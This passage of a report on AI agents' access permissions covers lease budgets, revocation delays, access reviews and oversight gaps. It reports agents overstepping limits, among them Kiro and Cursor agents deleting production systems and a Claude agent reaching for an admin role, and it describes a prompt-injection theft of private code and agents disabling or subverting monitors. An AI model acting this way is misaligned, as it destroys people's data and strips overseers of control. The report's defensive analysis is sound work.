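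In the worked example, the budget holds up to 600 units and regains 5 units a minute. Each minute of a lease uses units equal to the permission's weight, multiplied by the penalty for approaching a forbidden combination and by a second factor for repeated requests. This second factor starts at 1 and rises by 0.25 for each earlier request, and each increase halves every 30 minutes. If the budget reaches zero, the system that issues credentials withdraws all access above the baseline. If too few units remain for a new request, the request goes to the agent's owner.

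Parkinson and colleagues simulated an agent that had to fix a failing software build. It leased read access for 1.5 units a minute, found the fault after six minutes and then leased write access too, which raised the cost to 14 units a minute. Six minutes later it returned both permissions, having spent 93 units. Holding both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240 units. Leasing them only as needed also reduced weighted authority-time from 80 power-minutes to 30.

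In a second simulation, planted text told an agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent leased read access to a new private repository every minute, and the cost rose from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The budget was too small for a ninth repository and soon ran out, which ended the agent's access to the first eight. By then it had held each one for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to read the code. It was the ban on combining private data, untrusted text and an outside channel that prevented publication, not the budget.

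The budget does set a limit on authority-time that holds however the agent behaves:

- Weighted authority-time above the baseline ≤ budget at the start + refill rate × length of the period + any extra the owner approves

Over a day, the example's settings allow at most 600 + 5 × 1,440 = 7,800 power-minutes, or 130 power-hours, if the owner approves nothing extra. That limit is loose, because holding one write permission all day uses only 72 power-hours. The multipliers make it tighter for powerful permissions. An agent that renewed a lease on writing to one repository every 20 minutes would not have enough budget for another renewal after about 100 minutes. But renewing a lease on reading one private repository every hour would use about 3.25 units a minute, which is slower than the budget refills. The agent could therefore keep that permission indefinitely, so the developer would still need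 to count the hours held.

The settings are illustrative, and Parkinson and colleagues have only proposed the scheme, not tried it with real agents. They say it is an open question whether an agent would respond to the prices. An agent might also save its budget by leaving the task unfinished.

### Grants that still work after they should have ended

An end date may exist only in the register. An engineer might enter 30 June, but the system that controls access has no field for an end date, or the program that should remove expired grants has stopped running. The permission then lasts until someone notices, perhaps at the next periodic review.

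Many organisations seem to have no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ends. Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 staff. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42% of the IT and security leaders said their organisations lacked one. Some relied on scheduled removals or audits, and others on employees to disconnect the tools.

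Delinea sells just-in-time authorisation, so it benefits if companies believe they have this problem. Respondents described their own organisations, and the questions covered AI tools in general as well as agents. The survey didn't test whether automatic removal worked at the other organisations, so 42% could understate the problem. Enforcement at the moment of action was weakest in the systems that build and deploy software and in Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. Those environments resemble an AI developer's training systems more than office applications do, but the survey doesn't report results for AI developers separately.

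Credentials can outlast the grant that justified them. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, issues temporary credentials that last 12 hours by default and up to 36, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. If the log watcher's grant ends after two hours but its credential has the default length, the credential keeps working unless the developer cuts it off. AWS checks a role's permissions whenever someone uses one of its credentials, so removing a permission from the role blocks that use within a few minutes, but it does so for every instance of the role. To cut off a single instance, an administrator has to write a rule that denies access to its session.

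Removing the role's permissions may still not end the agent's access. On AWS, a resource such as a store of training data can have its own policy that names the agent directly. The agent can then keep using the data until an administrator adds an explicit denial.

An agent may also have used one credential to obtain another. *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that a common standard for exchanging access tokens doesn't require a lasting link between the old token and the new one, so whether revoking the old token also ends the new one depends on how each company built its system. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent may have used a token to start a long-running job, or to approve an operation that no longer checks the token when it finishes. If the log watcher queued 20 repaired runs before its access ended, those runs may still start.

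Making revocation faster can make ordinary work slower. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes this tradeoff. A service that verifies tokens by itself responds quickly but may accept a revoked token, while one that checks with a central system each time has current information but delays every action. Writing a short expiry time into the token reduces the problem, because the service can check the time locally. The slower check may be justified for the most damaging permissions.

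Access is harder to revoke when agents pass it to other agents. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) cites the OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, as calling revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of delegation in which agents narrow a token's permissions and pass it on offline.

If a system checks access only when a session starts, the session may continue after its credential stops working. Help Net Security reports that some organisations can revoke an agent's credentials immediately but need more time to end its session, during which the agent may be able to keep working. When a grant ends, the system should therefore disable the credential and close any session opened with it.

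Agents can also keep running after the person who deployed them leaves the organisation. In October 2026 Delinea (2026) published a survey of 1,000 senior finance leaders in the US and UK, 879 of whom used AI in critical business applications. "A sizable share" reported such agents, but the announcement gives no figure. Cequence (2026), another security company, found that organisations had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots. It says many of these had real credentials that nobody cleaned up, but gives no number.

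A developer can measure this by comparing each role's owner with current staff records every week, then counting the roles whose owner has left or changed teams and the permission-hours each role has accumulated since then. An executive at the identity company JumpCloud, writing in ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, recommends giving every agent a named owner and its access an expiry date. The two safeguards work best if they are independent. If only the owner gets the reminder that a grant is about to expire, both fail when the owner leaves.

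### Testing revocation with the old credential

The way to find out whether access has ended is to try using it. Leon did this for Aikido, a security company, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials over two days, Leon created a key for Google's cloud services, deleted it and then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

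In the trials, deleted Google keys continued to work for a median of about 16 minutes, although Google's console displayed a message that a deleted key could no longer make requests. The delays ranged from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23. Two other types of Google credential stopped working after about one minute and about five seconds, so the delay depends on the type of credential. Aikido reported the result to Google, which closed the report without planning a fix. According to Leon, Google regards the delay as a known property of the system rather than a security problem.

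The keys stopped working on some servers before others because the deletion did not reach every server at once. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. In the second trial, a single request would have had a 95% chance of failing even though the key still worked. If each request has an independent 5% chance of success, a tester needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of at least one success. A developer that tried the key once after a minute and again after an hour could easily get two refusals and conclude that revocation had been immediate.

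The hypothetical developer can test its own systems with a dummy role that is set up the same way as the log watcher and can edit only a dummy configuration. A script first confirms that the credential works, since otherwise a later refusal might be due to a typing error. The developer then withdraws the grant, and the script keeps sending requests from several locations until none has succeeded for 30 minutes. The revocation delay is the time from the withdrawal to the last success. To test expiry, the developer repeats the test but lets the grant reach its end date instead of withdrawing it.

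The old credential is only one of the routes to check. The script should also try the following:

- a second token that the role obtained with the first
- a session that was already open when the grant ended
- a job that the role scheduled beforehand
- a request to renew the expired lease

The developer should report the longest delay as well as the median, because an attacker can keep trying a key until the last server rejects it. The same delay matters more for a shorter lease. If a 20-minute lease ends with someone deleting the key, and the key works for another 16 minutes after that, the agent has access for 36 minutes, 80% longer than the register shows. Leon argues that delays of this length defeat the purpose of issuing keys just in time.

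### End dates at the hypothetical developer

In the ledger for the hypothetical developer's two quarters, active grants rose from 1,060 to 1,270. The end dates show a larger change.

| | End of quarter 1 | End of quarter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Active grants | 1,060 | 1,270 |
| Grants without an end date | 530 | 870 |
| Grants with an end date | 530 | 400 |
| Standing share | 50% | 69% |

The number of grants without an end date rose by 340. The total rose by less because the number with an end date fell by 130. Unless staff removed end dates from existing grants, at least 340 of the 420 grants they added in quarter 2 had no end date.

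Of the 400 grants with an end date, 60 are past it and still work, an overdue share of 15%. This share excludes the other 870 grants, which have no end date and so can never become overdue. A manager who saw only the overdue share might wrongly conclude that 85% of the agents' access was under control. Altogether, 930 of the 1,270 grants, or 73%, either have no end date or still work after it.

The 15% figure also doesn't measure how often expiry fails, because most of the 400 grants haven't reached their end date yet. If 150 grants were due to end in quarter 2 and 60 of them didn't, expiry failed 40% of the time.

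The developer could reduce the overdue share to zero just by deleting the end dates of the 60 overdue grants. No agent would lose access, and the standing share would rise from 69% to 73%. Reports should therefore give both shares together.

Large numbers of temporary grants can also hide standing access. If the developer also issued the 5,000 one-hour grants that distorted its revocation ratio, it could truthfully report that 92% of quarter 2's new grants lasted an hour. Those grants would add 5,000 hours of authority-time, while the 870 grants without an end date would add nearly 1.9 million hours if held for the full 90-day quarter.

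### Evidence on standing access and its consequences

Surveys suggest that companies' agents usually have standing access, though the surveys come from companies that sell alternatives to it. Cequence and the research firm EMA found that 33% of organisations gave their agents only the access they needed. The rest relied on broad standing permissions, but 94% of the IT and security leaders surveyed were confident that their agents didn't have too much access. In an earlier survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, Delinea (2026) found that 59% of organisations lacked workable alternatives to standing privileged access for agents and other automated accounts. These surveys count organisations rather than grants or hours of access, so a company with ten standing grants could give the same answer as one with ten thousand.

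In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (November 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues classified 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of failure. One type, "overextension of delegated authority", covers grants that remain available after their original conditions have changed and nobody has renewed, narrowed or withdrawn them. It accounted for 44 incidents, about 6% of the total. The agent was taking the lead in 28 of these, and in the other 16 a person was directing it or taking part at each step.

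Microsoft's Copilot assistant continued to return stored content, including keys and tokens, from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private. These changes ended access to the originals but not to the stored copies. Likewise, if an agent at an AI developer has saved a copy of model weights elsewhere, withdrawing its permission to read the original file doesn't remove the copy. Testing the old credential would show that the revocation had worked, but it wouldn't detect the copy.

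In another case, Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an AWS engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug in December 2025. This let Kiro bypass the usual requirement that two people approve a production change. It deleted and rebuilt the environment, and a service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. This failure had less to do with how long access lasted. The engineer's grant may have been current and justified for the engineer, so the overdue share would not have revealed the danger, though calculating the agent's effective authority could have.

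The 44 incidents are evidence of what can go wrong, but they do not show how common the problem is. The databases contain failures that became public, and Wang and colleagues warn against using their counts to estimate prevalence. Companies also have little reason to publicise an expired grant that caused no harm.

In another of the incidents, a Cursor coding agent at the software company PocketOS was working on a routine task in a test environment. It used a token issued for managing internet domains, which also carried authority over the live system, and deleted the company's production database and backups in about nine seconds. A two-hour lease on that token would have lasted 800 times as long as the deletion took. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend either forbidding agents to take actions that nobody can undo or requiring approval for each one.

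## Testing whether periodic access reviews remove anything

Of the hypothetical developer's 1,270 active grants, 870 have no end date and last until someone removes them. Organisations usually rely on access reviews to do this, in which a responsible person checks each grant at set intervals and either confirms or removes it. According to Parkinson and colleagues, the older access systems that agents work on top of are reviewed "periodically, if at all".

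The records of a review look much the same whether reviewers checked access carefully or simply approved everything, so the developer has to test whether its reviews work.

### How a review works

Suppose the developer reviews the log watcher, whose project ended months ago. The review has six steps:

1. **Scope.** The security team lists what the role can do, including its indirect reach. For the log watcher this means seven permissions, not just the three in the register.
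2. **Reviewer.** The team assigns the list to someone who knows the work.
3. **Evidence.** The reviewer sees the role's purpose, who asked for each permission and why, when an agent last used it, and what it allows in practice.
4. **Decision.** The reviewer removes, narrows or keeps each permission, and gives a reason and an end date for anything kept.
5. **Removal.** An administrator withdraws the grant and disables any credentials issued under it.
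6. **Confirmation.** A script tries the old credentials until the system consistently refuses them.

The second step is hard in practice. For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009) interviewed 13 people who managed access to files, rooms or buildings at five organisations. They found that the people who decided who should have access often couldn't see or change the settings, while those who could change them often didn't know what changes the work required. One administrator said his own memory was the most complete documentation his organisation had.

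The same split could occur at an AI developer. A review of this role needs both the log watcher's owner, who knows that the project has ended but may not know about the shared storage key, and the cluster's administrator, who knows about the key but not about the project.

Reviewers who are required to justify each permission don't always give a reason. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten access management specialists for *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*. One specialist had required reviewers to write a note for each permission, but one reviewer entered question marks every time, and the software accepted them.

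### Existing requirements

Regulators already demand periodic reviews in some industries. Baumer and colleagues name two US laws, Sarbanes-Oxley on corporate financial reporting and HIPAA on health information, as well as the Basel III banking rules and MaRisk, the German financial supervisor's requirements for risk management. Groll (2025) writes in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* that organisations have to document the results for auditors.

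Most reviews are required only once a year. Some organisations run them every quarter, hoping that low participation in one review won't make them fail the requirement. An annual cycle is slow for agents. If a team creates a role just after one review and abandons it two months later, the role keeps its access for another ten months before anyone has to review it.

### Research on human reviewers

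Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew which permissions were excessive. They asked 102 participants, mostly students with a background in business informatics and IT security, to review 160 permissions in a fictitious marketing department, half of which were excessive. A one-page description of the department's three teams contained enough information to judge every permission correctly.

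Participants took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per permission, and removed about 70 permissions each. The share of permissions that were excessive fell from 50% to 21.6%. These averages imply that a typical participant removed about 61 of the 80 excessive permissions and 9 of the 80 necessary ones.

The participants left about a quarter of the excessive permissions in place, even though they had all the information they needed and no colleague would complain about losing access. Baumer and a co-author work for Nexis, which sells the review software used in the experiment.

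Reviewers in real organisations seem to remove far less. The ten specialists estimated that 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organisations are excessive. But Baumer and colleagues cite a case study from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) in which reviewers removed only 1.2% of the permissions they checked. If the specialists' estimate held there and every removal was correct, the reviewers caught about 5% of the excess. This figure is rough because the specialists' estimate is a judgement and did not come from the organisation in the case study.

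According to Groll, reviewers approve access they should remove because they have too many decisions to make, they may not understand what a permission allows, and removing it could disrupt someone's work. Baumer and colleagues add that a reviewer takes sole blame for a wrong removal but shares responsibility for a wrong approval with everyone who approved the permission in earlier reviews.

Better software can make access reviews more efficient, but it may not make them more accurate. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, concluded from interviews that reviewers need to know about the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the access policy. They designed an interface around these needs and compared it with two commercial systems in a study of 340 participants. The new interface made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks,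 but it improved accuracy in only one task and reduced it in another.

### Measures that are better than completion rate

The completion rate is the share of assigned items that reviewers have answered. It is easy to calculate, but it can't distinguish careful work from carelessness. One participant in Baumer and colleagues' experiment approved all 160 permissions, which would count as 100% complete. A developer can learn more from the following measures:

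- Removal rate = grants marked for removal ÷ grants reviewed
- Time per decision = the median time between one decision and the next
- Removals carried out = removals confirmed by a test of the old credential ÷ grants marked for removal
- Reversal rate = removed grants that staff restore within, say, 30 days ÷ grants removed
- Detection rate = planted records marked for removal ÷ planted records in the review

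A low removal rate, such as 1% of grants, may mean that reviewers are inattentive or that the developer has very little surplus access because most of its grants expire automatically. Like the revocation ratio, the removal rate needs a breakdown by level of power, so that removals of harmless read permissions don't inflate it.

Time per decision is useful mainly for finding reviewers who can't have considered the items. Baumer and colleagues found no significant correlation between how long a review took and its quality. But the six participants who finished in six minutes or less, at about two seconds per permission, averaged 77% accuracy, compared with 91% for all participants. With only six people, a single reviewer who rejected everything could account for much of the difference. A developer could ask a second person to check very fast reviews without assuming they are wrong.

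The time a review requires also indicates whether it is realistic. If ten owners evenly split the hypothetical developer's 1,270 grants, each has 127 to review. An owner who spends eight seconds on each grant finishes in 17 minutes. Spending two minutes on each, enough time to read the original reason and check when the permission was last used, takes more than four hours.

The developer can also ask reviewers to rate their own performance. In the experiment, participants' self-ratings correlated fairly strongly with their accuracy (0.61). However, an employee answering to an auditor might have something to lose by admitting a poor performance, which these participants did not.

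### Planting records that give no access

Nobody knows how many of the grants in a review are excessive outside an experiment. The developer can estimate the number by adding some fictitious excessive grants and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Suppose a reviewer receives 280 real grants and 20 planted records, and marks 12 real grants and 8 planted records for removal.

- Detection rate = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%
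- Estimated number of excessive real grants = 12 ÷ 0.40 = 30
- Estimated number still in place = 30 − 12 = 18

The usual measures show that this reviewer completed every item and removed 4% of the real grants. The planted records also indicate that the reviewer probably left about 18 excessive grants in place.

The estimate depends on the reviewer being as likely to catch a real excessive grant as a planted one. If the planted records are too obvious, such as a log-reading agent with permission to delete the whole cluster, the detection rate will be too high and the estimate of remaining excessive grants too low. The estimate also depends on all 12 removals being correct. If 4 of them were mistakes, the reviewer found only 8 excessive grants, and the estimated total falls to 8 ÷ 0.40 = 20, with 12 still in place.

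Twenty planted records also give an imprecise result. A reviewer who caught 8 of 20 could have a true detection rate from about 19% to 64%, at 95% confidence. The estimated number of excessive grants then ranges from about 19 to 63. Adding more planted records to one review would narrow the range but also waste the reviewer's time and make excessive grants seem more common than they are. The developer can instead combine results from several reviewers or quarters.

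A planted record must never give an agent real access. It should appear only in the list the reviewer sees, or refer to a dummy role and an empty resource. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted records where neither reviewers nor agents can read it, and make sure that approving a planted record doesn't grant real access.

The planted records also need a believable history of use. If the review shows when each permission was last used, and every planted record is marked "never", reviewers will soon learn to recognise them. Some should imitate permissions that agents use but don't need, because a check of the logs would miss those.

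A reviewer who removes everything will catch all the planted records, so the developer should also include some real permissions that it knows are necessary, and intercept any decision to remove them before an administrator acts on it. The developer should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not which items are part of one. If reviewers don't know about the tests, the first person to discover a planted record may reasonably feel tricked.

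### How often to review

An excessive grant lasts longer if reviews are rare or reviewers often miss it. If each review has the same chance of catching it, and the grant can become excessive at any point between reviews, then:

- Average life of an excessive grant = time between reviews × (1 ÷ detection rate − ½)

With a review every 90 days and a detection rate of 40%, an unneeded grant remains for an average of 45 days before its first review. Catching it takes an average of 2.5 reviews, which adds 1.5 intervals, or 135 days, for a total of 180 days.

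| Time between reviews | Detection rate | Average life of an excessive grant |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 40% | 730 days |
| 90 days | 40% | 180 days |
| 90 days | 80% | 68 days |
| 90 days | 5% | 1,755 days |
| 30 days | 40% | 60 days |
| 30 days | 15% | 185 days |

Reviewing every month instead of every quarter would cut the average life of an excessive grant to 60 days, but only if reviewers stayed as careful while making three times as many decisions. If the extra work reduced their detection rate from 40% to 15%, excessive grants would last slightly longer than they did under quarterly reviews. At the 5% detection rate implied by the case study, an excessive grant would last an average of nearly five years under quarterly reviews.

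The average life of an excessive grant also determines how many exist at once. If 40 of the hypothetical developer's grants become excessive each quarter and last 180 days on average, about 80 will be in place at any time.

Excessive grants last longer when administrators don't complete the removals. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of excessive grants at each review, but administrators carry out only three-quarters of the removals. Each review then ends 30% of the excessive grants, and the average time they last rises from 180 to 255 days.

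The formula is probably optimistic, because the chance of detection isn't the same at every review. A reviewer who didn't understand a permission in March is unlikely to understand it in June, and may take the March approval as evidence that somebody checked it. If reviewers always catch the same 40% of excessive grants and never recognise the other 60%, reviewing more often won't remove any of that 60%, though assigning a different reviewer might. The developer can check for this by planting the same kinds of record in successive reviews and seeing whether reviewers keep missing the same ones.

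### Reviews triggered by a change

A developer can also review a role when something happens to make its permissions out of date. KuppingerCole, an analyst firm, gives reorganisations, job changes and security incidents as examples of such events. For an agent role, three events matter most:

- **A new task.** Permissions that the old task required may now be surplus.
- **A new owner.** The previous owner can still explain why the role has each permission, but may not be available at the next scheduled review.
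- **A new model.** Nobody may have granted the role anything, but a different model may use the same permissions differently. In the tests of tool choice described earlier, models with the same tools varied widely in how often they used the most powerful ones.

Bauer and colleagues describe a case in which an employee's access should have been removed when he changed jobs. He moved from a compliance role at the French bank Société Générale, in which he monitored trading, to a job as a trader, but kept his old access rights. He used these and his knowledge of the compliance work to make trades far beyond what the bank allowed, and in 2008 the bank reported a loss of $7.2 billion. An agent whose role changes from monitoring training runs to carrying them out could likewise keep access to the systems meant to monitor it.

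Suppose the hypothetical developer keeps its quarterly reviews but also reviews each role within a week of a change, and reviewers again catch 40% of the excessive grants. A grant made excessive by the change then lasts about 115 days on average, rather than 180. That total is up to seven days before the extra review plus 108 days, because the reviewer misses 60% of these grants and the missed ones last another 180 days on average.

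The extra reviews could add a lot of work. If each of the developer's 50 roles has ten such changes a year, and each one leads to a full review, reviewers will face 12,700 decisions a year on top of the 5,080 from quarterly reviews. Baumer and colleagues suggest limiting some reviews to permissions that have changed or that nobody has reviewed. After a model change, for example, the developer could check only administrative permissions and write access to monitoring systems.

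Triggered reviews can't replace scheduled ones, because they depend on someone recording the change. The end of the log watcher's project was an important change, but projects often end when people stop working on them, without anyone submitting a form that could start a review.

### Approving an agent's requests one at a time

Some developers ask people to approve an agent's actions as they happen, but this may not make periodic reviews less important, because the evidence suggests that people approve nearly everything in this setting too. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate, which is Anthropic's figure for permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

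A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only 1 in 1,000 requests is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 99.9%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they seem to scrutinise some decisions.

To test whether people approve requests because the requests are sound or because they aren't paying attention, Anthropic used a version of the planted-record test. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to join a coding study in a test environment. Once in each session, the study replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

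This is good evidence that people can approve a dangerous request without noticing it, and that they do so more often as requests accumulate. The exact rate may not apply elsewhere, because the testers knew they were being evaluated but had less to lose than an engineer working on their own project with their own files at risk. Anthropic also used the result to support replacing most of these prompts with its own automated check.

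Frequent prompts can also lead people to create standing access. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved certain shell commands in advance. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many others let Claude run programs in a general-purpose language such as Python, which allows nearly as much. Such rules stay in a settings file after the task ends, so a periodic review should cover these files as well as the grants in the register.

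### Comprehension audits

A reviewer can pay attention and still not understand what they are approving. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving an AI system's work requires understanding it, and they propose comprehension audits to check whether the people responsible understand the work.

As part of their case, they studied human review of code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, in early 2024 and in three quarters from late 2025 to mid-2026. For changes with no detected AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, though only to about 40%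 in a fixed set of active projects.

Reviewers' comments per line of code fell more sharply. By June 2026, they had dropped to 36% of their early 2024 level on changes with detected AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of declining attention.

The decline may partly reflect growth in the amount of code. A typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code by mid-2026. If all code grew at that rate and the number of comments stayed the same, comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of their earlier level. Reviewers could therefore be working as hard as before but have much more to read, although the average line would still receive less attention.

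The review rate for most changes stayed nearly flat over the same period, so it is a poor indicator in the same way that an access review's completion rate is. Someone formally reviewed most of the code, but the rate doesn't measure how closely they examined it.

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. After studying it, they give the people responsible short notice of a meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes. Those people have to explain the design, how the software behaves and why they made their decisions, without using AI to answer. They don't have to explain model behavior that the field doesn't understand. At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect of the work. If nobody can, the developer pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the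 problem.

Auditors can find a widespread problem with a fairly small sample. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, since 1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99. If only 5% would fail, they need to audit 90 for the same chance.

Nobody has yet piloted these audits at a leading AI developer, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature. They also recognise that people could cram for the meeting, and that auditors who depend on a developer for revenue or access may hesitate to fail it.

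The method could be adapted to access reviews. Each quarter, the hypothetical developer could choose 17 approved grants at random and ask the reviewer of each to explain, without preparation, what the permission allows, which task needs it and what would stop working without it. If reviewers couldn't explain a quarter of the grants they had approved, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of those. Expecting such questions might also make reviewers more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people check automated work more thoroughly when they feel accountable for the decision.

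It makes more sense to require reviewers to understand a permission before keeping it than before removing it. A reviewer who can't tell what a permission is for has no good reason to approve it, but can safely remove it if the developer can restore it quickly and the agent's work can wait. The main exceptions are permissions that agents need in an emergency or for monitoring, where even a short interruption could do harm.

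### AI-assisted review

An AI system could check all 1,270 grants every night, compare each one with the role's purpose and logs, and explain what an obscure permission allows. Human reviewers don't have the time to do this and often lack the knowledge.

The best evidence for using an automated classifier comes from Anthropic's test, in which the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and its performance didn't decline over a session. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and rejected only 6 that it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the classifier stopped alone. Anthropic also reports an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked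 the attempt.

These results concern individual actions, which are easier to judge than whether a role still needs a permission. A dangerous command may be recognisable from its text, but the need for a permission depends on what the role's team is doing and plans to do. In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. An AI reviewer could make a similar mistake by treating "support the training team" as a reason to keep almost any permission.

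Training an AI reviewer on people's past decisions would not solve this problem. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 people which personal data they would let an AI assistant share in everyday situations. A model trained on their answers predicted their decisions with 85% accuracy. But participants allowed the assistant to share data about 38% of the time even when they had judged the data unnecessary for the task, compared with about 78% when they believed the data were necessary. A system that imitates such decisions accurately will also approve too much, so an AI reviewer trained on an organisation's old access reviews could learn to approve nearly 99% of the access it reviews.

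An AI system that reviews agents' access may share their blind spots if it uses the same model. Parkinson and colleagues warn that models used as monitors can be subverted. An attacker could hide instructions in the written purpose of a role or in a log entry that the reviewer reads. Anthropic reduces a similar risk by hiding the agent's explanations from its classifier, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving an action. An AI reviewer could likewise work from the register and the access logs and ignore any argument an agent makes for keeping its permissions.

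The AI reviewer also needs read access to the register and the logs, and if it can change grants, it has write access to part of the monitoring systems. The developer can limit the damage it could do by letting it remove ordinary permissions but never add or renew any. Removing the permissions of an agent that watches training runs could still be dangerous, so a person should decide on those removals.

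Many developers will prefer to let AI recommend and people decide. Baumer and colleagues' experiment suggests how recommendations might affect reviewers. One group of 34 saw "accept" preselected for every permission, another saw "reject", and a third saw no preselection. Preselecting answers saved time and reduced stress without significantly changing the quality of the decisions. The researchers then regrouped the decisions to simulate reviews in which the preselected answer was always right or always wrong. When it was right, 17.8% of the remaining permissions were excessive, compared with 23.8% when it was wrong.

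The suggestions thus influenced the participants, but participants often overruled them, including many that were correct. They might have followed suggestions more readily from a system with a good record. Each participant saw the same answer preselected throughout, so they had little reason to trust it.

The developer can measure how much an AI reviewer's recommendations influence human reviewers by planting records that should be rejected. It can have the AI recommend approval for some of them and count how many the human reviewers still reject. It can also ask people to decide on a sample of grants before they see any recommendation. If reviewers catch 40% of planted records on their own but only 10% when the AI has recommended approval, human review adds little to the AI's decisions.

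## Deciding which trends signal a loss of human control

Growth in agents' access doesn't by itself mean that people are losing control. Access can grow for good reasons, and people can lose control while it stays flat. Chan and colleagues separate the two questions with a quantity they call the oversight gap:

- Oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

They don't give a unit for the gap. Suppose, for example, that a developer counts the agent actions each week that are important enough for a person to check, and how many of them someone checks carefully. If 100 need checking and people check 90, the gap is 10. New permissions then raise the number that need checking to 200. The gap stays at 10 if the developer adds staff or better tools and people check 190, but it grows to 80 if they check only 120.

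New permissions usually increase the oversight needed, because agents can do more that might go wrong. They are evidence of lost control only if the oversight achieved fails to keep up. Automation can affect both the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. Chan and colleagues point out that faster agents produce more code and decisions to review, and that researchers who stop working with the code may lose the knowledge to spot errors. But automation can also free researchers' time for oversight, and more reliable agents need less of it.

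The gap can also open suddenly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical incident in which automated monitors flag 5,000 cases. If people reviewed 50 a week, as they do at Anthropic, clearing the backlog would take nearly two years. Staff could work faster in an emergency, but perhaps not fast enough.

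### Three views of growing access

One view is that agents have more access mainly because they do more work and do it more reliably. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026 and, according to Pistillo and colleagues, 5.7 in November. It would be strange if agents' work nearly doubled in three months and their access didn't grow. Delegation also doesn't always reduce control. Chan and colleagues compare it to the move to higher-level programming languages, which let programmers write more complex software that still did roughly what they intended. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers see AI's use in research as mundane, like the adoption of spreadsheets.

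The workload view depends on agents being reliable, but a good record on ordinary tasks is limited evidence about rare, damaging ones. On the precautionary view, any growth in authority that no person supervises is therefore a warning. Pistillo and colleagues argue that developers can't verify what goals their agents pursue. They note that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one deliberately given harmful training. An agent with a clean record may therefore only have had no reason to misbehave, whereas its permissions limit the harm it can do either way. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) focuses on permissions and deployment settings because developers can change them today, without first determining what a model can do or is inclined to do.

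The precautionary view also explains how organisations could lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that they give control away "one delegation at a time". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) maintains that loss of control is a matter of degree. If so, a developer that waits for one unmistakable event will act too late.

Under this view, every growing developer would set off the alarm every quarter, whether it was run well or badly. Some of the figures behind the view also sound worse than they are. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's reports that people review about 0.0001% of agent transcripts or less. That share would halve if agents did twice as much harmless work, even if people still saw every dangerous case.

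On the monitoring view, authority over monitoring systems and access rules is what matters, because an agent that controls them can hide damage or give itself more access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise treats the importance of the systems an agent interacts with as a risk factor separate from its permissions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and Anthropic has acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring.

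But an agent can weaken monitoring without any permission on a monitoring system. If it prepares training data for a detector model, it influences what the detector catches. People may also be unable to stop an agent simply because they depend on its work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that what humans cannot do matters more than what AI systems can do. So although the monitoring view is the best guide to which grants to examine first, a developer also has to test what its staff can still do.

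### Evidence that would separate the views

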